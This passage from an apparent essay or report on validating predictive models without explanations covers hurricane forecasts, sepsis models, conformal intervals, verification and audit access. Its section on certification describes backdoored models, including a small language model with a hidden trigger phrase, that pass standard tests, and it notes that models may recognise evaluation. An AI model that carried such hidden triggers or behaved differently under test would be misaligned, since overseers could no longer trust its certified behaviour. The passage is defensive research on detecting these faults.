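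A score is proper if stating the true probability always gives the best result on average. The Brier score, (p − y)², is proper. If the true probability is q, its average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is the part that no forecaster can remove, and it differs from one ward to another. Forecasters therefore often compare a model's score with that of a simple baseline, such as the historical average. A model that does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

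Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to test because the storm's actual path is soon known. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, reports the season's errors up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google DeepMind's AI model had smaller track errors than any other publicly available model. Its track errors were also smaller than those of the official US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones. The most accurate strength forecasts came from the NHC's HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their biases.

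Forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors, so the strength of this evidence depends more on the number of storms than on the number of forecasts. But the result has held in more than one season, since DeepMind's model also beat the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* in August that the model's three-day forecasts were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

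Scoring each output separately can also reveal a fault that a single overall score would hide. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but had negative skill on storm strength. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when applied to the 2025 storms. Lowry still advises caution, partly because the correction does not yet cover the sets of runs that professional forecasters rely on.

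The NHC started using AI models in its operations in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended forecasts in 2026, according to the AFP report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026). Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that a single model's forecast can change greatly from one run to the next. Specialists therefore decide which models best capture a storm and blend them, using live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's current structure.

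The model had a public success in October with Hurricane Isaias. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first showed the storm heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's showed it heading towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. One storm is weak evidence, and the two seasons of scores are much better.

Forecasters also want steadiness, which average track error does not measure. DeepMind's model had the smallest errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its early forecasts jumped about. The NHC shifted its forecast steadily eastwards. It knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials order evacuations based on its forecasts. James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on Lowell's track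 sooner. A tester could score steadiness by measuring how far the predicted position for a given hour moves between runs. Unlike track error, this score would not require the storm's actual position.

### A sepsis model that did worse outside

Medicine has had more trouble with the same kind of test. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model that gives every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

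In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

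Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened. A model can do well on that definition by predicting that doctors are about to act. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

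In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
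| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Some of the fall in performance may reflect how little a patient's record contains early in a stay. But the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection, so a high score was often for a patient whose infection they already suspected.

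In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) imagine a clinician who sees a 73% risk of sepsis for a patient who looks stable. She cannot tell whether the model has picked up early signs of illness or an accident of the data. They argue that if medicine gives up on readable methods, it is left with ones "that work until they fail". They accept that people can still probe a black box, but think that good questions come from understanding the method.

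Kamran and colleagues found the weakness by sorting predictions by time, without an explanation of how the model combined its inputs. They thought to ask about timing because they knew how hospitals work, although many doctors would have asked the same question after seeing a list of the inputs. The model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum that people can often read if somebody publishes it. Tests against outcomes showed how badly it performed despite its simple form.

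Epic had already begun work on a replacement, which it released in 2022. Epic also switched to an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version consists of gradient-boosted trees, which are harder to read, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics or related tests included, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

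The comparison shows that the less readable of two models can be the better one to use, and that hospitals can learn this from outcomes. Greater complexity may not be the reason the model was better, because Epic changed the definition, the training and the type of model at the same time.

Even the better model needs testing at each new site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need 37. At these settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

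In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham but hid the scores from clinicians, who therefore could not react to them. Across the same 198,494 visits, the model's AUROC was 0.94 for the definition behind US hospital quality reports, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for a definition used in public health surveillance. The researchers also recalculated its performance every week for about five months and found no decline.

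A sepsis model in use can look more accurate than it is, because its alerts can affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, part of the evidence that a patient has an infection is that staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient may then count as a case that the model predicted. A silent trial avoids this problem because staff do not see the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have affected their own results in this way, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced.

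Outside tests also do not guarantee that anyone will act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

A hospital can use past outcomes both to score a model and to attach a valid margin of error to each new prediction. Split conformal prediction produces such margins for any model, including one whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

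Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the hospital wants an interval that is wrong no more than 10% of the time. It collects 99 past patients whose records the developers did not use in training. For each one it calculates the size of the model's error,

sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|,

where f(xᵢ) is the predicted stay and yᵢ the actual one. It then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and picks the 90th. If that error is 2.5 days, every new prediction gets a margin of 2.5 days either way, so a predicted stay of six days becomes an interval from 3.5 to 8.5 days.

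When the next patient goes home, the hospital will have 100 errors, 99 old and one new. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, ignoring ties. The interval contains the true stay exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th of the old ones, which means it ranks among the first 90. The chance of that is 90 in 100, as guaranteed. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the hospital uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

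The argument does not depend on how the model works or how good it is. A terrible model also gets 90% coverage, but its intervals are too wide to be useful. Comparing two models by this method therefore requires looking at the width of their intervals as well as their coverage.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new patient is called exchangeability. It means that the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. It does not require errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. But it fails if the 99 patients had routine operations in summer and the next one arrives during a winter flu epidemic. It also fails if doctors start sending people home earlier because the model predicts a short stay.

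The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 patients that the hospital might have collected. An unlucky set makes the intervals too narrow for all later patients. The hospital's actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points with 99 cases, and by about one with 999.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers patients taken together. Suppose the intervals contain the true stay for 94% of patients without dementia, who make up four fifths of the total, and for 74% of patients with dementia. Overall coverage is

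0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%,

exactly as promised. Yet in 1,000 patients the intervals would be wrong for 48 of the 800 without dementia and 52 of the 200 with it. More than half of the mistakes would fall on a fifth of the patients.

The hospital can fix this by choosing a separate margin for each group from that group's past errors. It must know which groups to separate, and each group needs at least nine past cases for a 10% error rate, or many more for a stable margin. Since every patient belongs to many groups, by age, illness, ward and so on, the hospital soon has too few cases per group.

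### Tests that need no outcomes

Some predictions break a rule that a tester can check before the outcome is known. If a model gives a patient a 12% risk of dying within 24 hours and a 9% risk of dying within 48 hours, at least one of the figures is wrong, because anyone who dies within 24 hours also dies within 48. This check doesn't show the tester which figure is wrong.

Other rules specify how the output should respond when an input changes. Some changes should make no difference, such as moving a patient to another bed with the same equipment, or recording her temperature in Fahrenheit if the software converts it correctly. Others should move the output in a known direction. For example, a model that predicts a hospital's total costs should not predict lower costs when every price rises and nothing else changes.

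A model can pass many of these tests and still be useless. If it outputs 3% for every patient, its prediction never changes with the bed number, and its risk for 48 hours is never below its risk for 24 hours. Tests that require the prediction to change would catch this, but the tester still needs outcomes to find out whether the 3% is right. The rules can also be wrong. A rule that asthma must always raise the predicted risk of death would have revealed a fault in the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described, but it would wrongly reject a model meant to predict deaths among patients who receive intensive care.

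Computers can run such tests by the thousand, which raises the question of how many are enough. Suppose a tester draws 300 patients at random from last month's admissions, changes the bed number in each record and finds that no prediction moves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 passes in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of such cases failed, the probability of 300 tests without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it lower still. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, which is how the lender's auditor got 0.3% from 1,000 unchanged decisions. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

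An upper bound of 1% on a model's failure rate may not be low enough. A model that recalculates the risks of 400 patients every 15 minutes makes 38,400 predictions a day, so a 1% failure rate would mean 384 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The bound also holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests. It does not cover children if the 300 patients were all adults, or inputs chosen to cause a failure. If the developer repairs a fault found in testing, the repaired model needs to be tested on a fresh sample. A clean result on the same 300 cases would no longer support the bound, because the developer may have fixed only those cases.

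Formal verification can replace the sample with a proof about every input in a stated range. Consider a tiny neural network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

A developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to work out the range of each part separately. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each part lies between 0 and 1 and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the two parts can never both be 1.

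A more precise program splits the inputs into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second part is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first part is 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the program proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with only 32 such units could have more than four billion cases. Verification programs can skip many of these, but for large networks they often use the looser ranges instead. This is one reason a method like Zhong and colleagues' can fail to prove that a robust model is robust.

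Verification uses a model's weights, but nobody has to understand them. The same is true of the proofs that keep the weights secret. Verification is easier when the model is simple. For example, a nurse can see from the NEWS2 chart that a breathing rate above 20 always scores more points than one between 12 and 20. Shen denies that trust requires interpretability but accepts that interpretability can greatly reduce the amount of data a tester needs.

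### Answers that come with their own check

For some questions, a model can supply evidence that lets anybody check its answer. Linear programming, the search for the best plan under a set of limits, is a good example. Suppose a factory wants to make x + y as large as possible, subject to

x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 7.

A program outputs a best total of 3, with x = 2 and y = 1. The factory can easily check that this plan respects both limits, but not that no other plan is better. So the program also outputs a multiplier for each limit, 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Multiplying the limits by these numbers and adding the results gives x + y ≤ 1.6 + 1.4 = 3. The factory can therefore be sure that no plan beats 3, however the program found its answer.

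A recent and much harder example comes from the same subject. The plans that satisfy all the limits form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan, moves along the edges from corner to corner, so mathematicians want to know how many steps the shortest path between two corners might take. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that in a polytope with n flat sides in d dimensions, this path never takes more than n − d steps. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, so the proposed limit is three steps, which is the distance between opposite corners.

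In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample whose longest walk exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that some polynomial in n and d limits the number of steps. Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* that OpenAI released a disproof by an AI model on 24 November 2026. The disproof constructs polytopes on which the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial.

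Nobody could confirm this by examining the shapes. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports an AI system's estimate that the smallest of them has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

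Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. People have to trust the small core program that does the checking, but they don't need to trust the AI model that wrote the proof or know how it found the idea. Even a model that produced a hundred bad proofs for every good one would be useful, because Lean would reject the bad ones. The guarantee does not depend on the model's record or on whether the problem resembles earlier ones.

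Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists more than a hundred AI-written mathematics papers from OpenAI's collection and marks the groups that have Lean versions, whose proofs a computer can check. According to the collection's notes, "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A mathematician can therefore rely on the papers with Lean versions at once but has to read the others with care, although the same model wrote them all.

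Somebody still has to read the statement that Lean has checked, because if its definition of a polytope's sides were wrong, Lean would have certified a correct proof of a different theorem. Reading the statement is a much smaller task than following the proof, which takes up 57 pages in OpenAI's paper, and it requires knowledge of geometry rather than of the AI model.

A proof is also a kind of explanation, since it gives the reasons the theorem is true. Like the route drawn through the maze, it explains the problem and not the model's computation. Lean can check that the reasons are sound before anyone understands them. Mathematicians still want to understand the reasons, and one of them, Jesús De Loera, is planning an online seminar to study the new results, according to Kalai.

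Certainty about the theorem also does not settle how much it matters in practice. Huiberts concludes that no version of the simplex method that moves only between exact corners can be fast on every problem, but real software does not work that way. For instance, it slightly alters the limits or costs, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that one version of this technique makes the method fast.

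### What makes a prediction testable

All of these tests require a precise claim, such as "The storm's centre will be here on Friday at noon" or a theorem written in Lean. "This patient is at high risk of sepsis" becomes precise only once somebody defines sepsis and sets a time limit. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from Epic's new model does not mean a 60% risk, so anyone checking the score against the frequency of sepsis must first convert it into a probability.

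Feedback must also arrive while it is still useful. Forecasters can check a five-day hurricane forecast after five days and use the result to decide how much to trust the next one. A prediction of how long an artificial hip will last may take 20 years to check, and by then surgeons will be using different hips and probably a different model. Checking predictions against rules or proofs avoids this wait.

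The check must be independent of the model and of the people who want it to succeed. Lean's core, which checks proofs, is separate from the model that writes them, and a storm's position does not depend on the forecast. Epic's original definition of sepsis was less independent, because it dated the illness by the actions of the doctors the model was supposed to warn. Hospitals can often make the check more independent by setting the definition in advance, running the model without showing doctors its alerts, and letting outsiders calculate the scores.

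A prediction can meet these conditions without an account of how the model works, but some predictions meet none of them. Suppose a model scores prisoners on their "capacity for reform". People have not agreed on what counts as reform, it might take decades to appear, and the authorities would mostly observe it in prisoners whom the model had helped to release. An explanation might reveal that the scores depend on something absurd, such as the prisoner's postcode, but it could not show that the scores were right.

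## What tests on predictions cannot reveal

A hospital can compare thousands of predictions with outcomes and still know little about how its model handles a kind of patient the hospital has never had. Shakhovska and colleagues formalize this problem in a theorem and conclude that certifying a model's predictions cannot replace certifying its explanations. Their proof is correct, but whether anyone needs an explanation depends on how an examiner is allowed to collect evidence and on what the paper means by "explanation".

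### Two models with the same test results

Shakhovska and colleagues define a prediction-side certificate as any quantity calculated from the inputs, true outcomes and model outputs in the certification data, the cases used to approve the model. Examples include accuracy, calibration, the Brier score and the coverage of conformal intervals.

Suppose patient records have a field v for a portable ventilator that the hospital has not bought yet, so v is 0 for everyone in the certification data. Model A ignores the field. Model B is the same, except that it adds W · v to the log-odds of deterioration:

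s_B(x) = s_A(x) + W · v(x).

When v is 0, the last term is also 0, so both models give every tested patient the same risk. A table of inputs, outcomes and outputs would be the same for both models, and so would any number calculated from it. Accuracy is calculated by counting the correct rows, calibration by grouping the rows by predicted risk, and a conformal margin from the errors in the rows. Testing more patients from the same source would only add rows that are the same for both models.

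Then the hospital buys the ventilators, and v becomes 1 for patients who use one. If W is −8, a woman whose risk is 12% under model A has a risk of about 0.005% under model B, and no alert goes out.

According to the theorem, such a pair exists for any gap in later accuracy below 50 percentage points. An alarm based only on the certification data would therefore go off exactly as often for the good model as for the bad one. Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on an artificial task with 12 inputs, giving the dormant input a weight of 8 in the compromised model.

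| Measure | Sound model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on certification data | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Coverage on certification data | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Calibration error on certification data | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy once the dormant input is active | 82.4% | 40.9% |

A second theorem covers inputs that vary slightly rather than not at all. If the input's variance in the certification data is at most ε², the gap between the two models on any prediction-side certificate shrinks towards zero as ε does. In the experiment, the two models' coverage still differed by less than half a percentage point when ε was 0.1. A hospital would need nearly 14,000 patients to measure coverage of about 90% that precisely.

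### What one query adds

The theorem is about sampled cases, but an examiner with query access can also invent cases. She can take any tested patient's record, change the ventilator field from 0 to 1, and see model B's output fall from 12% to 0.005%. She doesn't have to suspect that field, because a program could change each of 97 inputs in turn to a value outside the tested patients' range.

Shakhovska and colleagues limit the theorem to certification data. But they conclude that when a vendor keeps the weights and gradients secret, nobody can certify a model against this kind of failure before use under the theorem's constraints. Those constraints don't apply to customers who can choose their own queries.

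The paper's "explanation certificate" is a profile of the model's sensitivity to each input. A program withholds the certificate if the profile's distance from a reference exceeds 0.20, and nobody has to read the profile.

The profile can be worked out from the model's outputs alone. In the ventilator example, the two outputs, 12% and 0.005%, have log-odds of about −2 and −10, so two queries recover the weight of −8. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a property as testable by queries if any two models that agree on every possible input must share it, and proves that sensitivity to an input is testable in this sense. Models A and B differ in sensitivity only because they give different outputs for some inputs that are missing from the certification data.

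Gradients can also be less informative than outputs. Suppose a third model adds −8v² to the log-odds instead of −8v. Its gradient with respect to v is −16v, which is 0 for every tested patient, so it doesn't show the fault. Running the model once with v = 1 would still expose it. Shakhovska and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by averaging sensitivities over a reference set in which every input varies, but running the two models on that set would also show that they differ.

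The paper's own experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed a similar limit. The model had a hidden response to a rare phrase. Coverage on ordinary texts stayed between 88% and 90%, even when the phrase switched nearly every prediction it was meant to switch. The paper acknowledges that feature attributions on the same texts also missed the fault. For a simpler text classifier, the sensitivity profile did move as a similar fault grew stronger, with its distance rising from 0.10 to 0.18. That is still under the limit of 0.20, so the certificate would have approved a classifier that a rare cue could mislead 88% of the time.

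The theorem refutes only the strongest of the three claims about doing without explanation, that evidence about inputs and outputs is enough by itself. It refutes that claim only for examiners who can't choose their cases, and doesn't show that an examiner who can choose inputs needs access to the internals. It also doesn't refute the modest claim, since neither the queries nor the sensitivity profile requires a human-readable account.

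### Faults that depend on a rare combination

Choosing what to test is harder when a fault depends on several inputs at once. Suppose model B differs from model A only when 20 yes-or-no inputs take one exact combination. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so a random query has about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the difference. Changing one input at a time also fails unless the examiner starts from a patient who already matches the other 19.

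Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of random tests needed to meet a rare condition at least once. If the condition occurs with probability ε in each test, about 3/ε tests give a 95% chance of meeting it, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound on a failure rate. For a single combination of the 20 inputs, that is about 3.1 million random queries. An examiner who never repeats a combination needs about 996,000 for the same chance, and to be certain she must try all 1,048,576. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves this by showing that if she leaves even one combination untried, a model with a fault only there would have produced the same outputs in her tests as a model with no fault.

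A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible input combinations. At a thousand queries a second, a computer could try them all in less than 18 minutes. With 60 such inputs, trying every combination would take more than 36,000 years, even at a million queries a second.

Srivastava gives the everyday example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow, while an owner in a cold region may drive through snow on nearly every trip. But the makers can test in snow, because everyone knows snow affects driving. The 20-input fault is worse because nobody has a reason to try that combination.

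Some information about the model's structure can make the search much shorter. Suppose the fault is in a decision tree that checks the 20 inputs one after another and returns the normal prediction at the first mismatch. If the provider also returns each case's path through the tree, the examiner can see which check failed, change that input and query again. She reaches the fault in at most 21 queries instead of a million. Yadav and colleagues prove that, for decision trees in general, the number of queries needed to find out whether a model is sensitive to an input grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

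The paths help because they reveal the tree's structure, whether or not anyone can read them. They are human-readable explanations, which seems to count against the modest claim, but a program could follow them just as well as a person, and a program with the tree itself could list every branch without any queries. Queries were enough to find large faults that depend on one or two known inputs, as in the planted-flaw audit. For faults in rare combinations of inputs, the second claim, that examiners need access to the internals but no readable account, is more plausible than the strongest one.

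*Checking Leakage Witnesses* and Srivastava both assume that the examiner has no useful idea where to look. In practice, examiners usually have some idea, but it comes from the kinds of failure they already know.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The theorem's two models are artificial, but ordinary training also produces models that match on the usual tests and differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The model a hospital gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting weights.

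In the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma, the misleading pattern was in the records, so any model that fitted them well would tend to learn it. With underspecification, by contrast, both good and bad models can fit the data, and the usual test does not distinguish between them.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's rank on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on the altered ones. Larger classifiers trained on far more images did better, but their standard deviation on pixelated images was still several times that on ordinary ones.

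Researchers studied models that predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Fifteen versions scored nearly the same on ordinary test data, between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found. The researchers then altered the records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

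These details partly reflect how a hospital works. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra ones for patients who worry them. Like the antibiotics in Epic's first sepsis model, the timing and choice of tests can reveal what staff already suspect. After the changes, the versions did worse and their scores spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the hospital could have avoided this weakness without losing accuracy.

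Even retraining the same design on the same data with a new random seed is an update that calls for fresh tests. D'Amour and colleagues found that passing one stress test is often weak evidence that a model will pass another, so each test has to match a requirement of the model's actual use. Later work tries to build those requirements into the model. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines what happens when a prostate cancer model's predictions violate clinicians' expectations, and draws on methods that restrict how a prediction may respond to an input.

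The stress tests needed only inputs and outputs. They are evidence against relying on held-out accuracy, but they also show what testers can find by choosing their queries.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, choose such queries systematically. Their images show three coloured handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two the network must classify as below 5 or as 5 and above. In the training images, digits of 5 and above were close to red and lower digits close to green, so a network could learn either shapes or colours. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no mistakes on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from those given by the rule about shapes 26% of the time. The networks had learned the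 colours, and Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no number of further images of the original kind could have shown which of the two they had learned.

The audit method starts with every candidate description of a network that fits the ordinary images. A program looks for an edit on which two candidates predict different outputs, makes the edit, and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It stops when no permitted edit could make the remaining candidates' predictions differ by more than 0.05. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image. In all 1,728 runs in which a correct description was among the candidates, the result held for every permitted edit. Random edits with the same stopping rule required more than eight times as much total editing, with larger edits weighted more heavily.

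The method can issue a false certificate when all the candidates are wrong in the same way. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built three networks in which the output bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. When they allowed edits to that unit as well as to the image, 97% of runs with the widest range of edits ended in a false certificate, without warning. The program missed the error because it only tried edits on which the candidates disagreed. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of the false certificates, so random testing is a useful safeguard even when an examiner has a better way to choose queries.

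### Using a model despite untested cases

A hospital may reasonably use a model without ruling out every hidden fault, especially if the alternative is worse. It can first restrict the model to the conditions it was tested in. If the software rejects any record with a value outside the tested range, it will reject every patient with the new ventilator, and models A and B give identical predictions for all the others. With this rule, the hospital avoids the hidden fault in the theorem's example without querying the model or inspecting its internals.

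Screening out cases unlike those tested works less well when the danger lies in a combination of inputs. Each of the 20 yes-or-no inputs may have taken both values in the tests, so checking each input separately would let a dangerous combination through. Refusing every untested combination would be too strict, because 10,000 tested patients can cover at most 1% of the roughly one million possible combinations.

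The system can also abstain, passing doubtful cases to a person. Shakhovska and colleagues tried this with a model that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward most. Its error rate fell from 29% on all messages to 23% when it answered only the 70% it was judged most competent to answer, and to 19% when it answered only half. People then have to handle the cases it leaves unanswered.

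Which errors get caught depends heavily on how the system decides that a prediction is doubtful. Model B's 0.005% looks like a very confident prediction, so a rule that hands over only uncertain predictions would keep it, while a rule based on how unfamiliar the input is would catch it. Shakhovska and colleagues saw the same difference in a system that combined predictions from the text of Reddit posts with predictions from data about their authors. After they corrupted the text, the error rate was 45% when the system gave more weight to the more confident prediction, and 31% when it gave less weight to inputs that had drifted from the tested ones.

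Monitoring can reveal faults that appear only in use. If accuracy falls from 82% to 41%, as in the theorem's experiment, a hospital that records outcomes will notice quickly. If the fault affects one patient in a thousand, the hospital will take longer to notice, and some patients will be harmed first. Shakhovska and colleagues propose a monitor that could give earlier warning because it doesn't wait for outcomes. On the Telegram data, its reading rose from 0.21 in January to 0.25 in March, while the error rate rose from 13% to 28%. Someone watching the monitor would have known that something had changed. But by May the reading had fallen to 0.24 while the error rate had climbed to 35%, so they might have thought the problem was easing when it was getting worse.

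### When auditors should see inside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more than query access. The best argument for giving them more is that a fault may appear only under conditions too rare to meet by chance, with too many possible conditions to search. Tests also provide weaker evidence if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors structural access without publishing a model, including audits on the vendor's premises and having a third party hold the weights.

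Small experiments suggest that examining a model's internals can help. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small neural networks to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. On strings with equal numbers but bad nesting, some followed one rule and some the other. A few classified them by the first bracket alone, which they could not have been doing on ordinary strings because that rule would have failed there.

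Li and colleagues could usually tell from a network's attention patterns on ordinary strings alone whether it would follow the nesting rule. These patterns record how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. When the researchers disabled the parts that produced them, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. The patterns helped predict behaviour but were a poor guide to the mechanism, which fits the claim that auditors need access but not an explanation. However, the researchers knew which two rules to expect, and anyone who knew that could have found the answer faster by testing the networks on a few badly nested strings.

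Much of the advantage that Srivastava finds in access to a model's internals comes from having cases from actual use. Srivastava proves that an evaluator limited to outputs can badly misjudge the risk in use, while one with a good enough probe of the internals can estimate it. But only the second evaluator may also draw on cases from actual use. If the probe recognises dangerous and ordinary cases correctly 90% of the time, Srivastava's formula guarantees an estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 62,000 cases. By standard statistics, someone who had cases from actual use and could tell which outputs were wrong would need only about 740 to do the same, without seeing the internals.

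Researchers who argue for more access differ on how much to expect from it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that internal states could be used to distinguish two models that behave the same way, if their computations differ, but does not claim that current tools can give robust guarantees. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) describes an "audit gap" between what laws assume auditors can verify and the access that independent auditors get. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) would still put evidence about behaviour first, because safety claims are about what a model does and an outside audit that relied mainly on reading internals would need the developer's cooperation.

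Evidence from a model's internals can be ambiguous in the same way as evidence from its outputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a hypothetical translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One unit becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. The unit might respond to "doctor", which would be a bias, or to "man", which would be correct grammar. An auditor cannot tell which from texts like those in the training data, and has to check whether the unit becomes active on a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor.

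## Turning a prediction into a decision

Even a model with no hidden faults only produces a number. Somebody has to decide what to do about it, and that requires knowing things the number doesn't include, starting with how much good and harm each action does.

### The risk at which treatment pays

Suppose the ward's doctors can treat a patient before she gets worse. On average, treatment gains 4 units of health for a patient who would otherwise deteriorate, and its side effects cost 1 unit for a patient who would not. If a patient's risk is p, the average result of treating her is

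4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

units. This is above zero when p is above 0.2, so the doctors should treat patients whose risk is over 20% and leave the others alone. In general, if treatment gains G for patients who need it and costs C for those who don't, the threshold is C/(G + C). The ward's alert has a lower threshold, 10%, because it only calls a doctor, which costs less than treatment.

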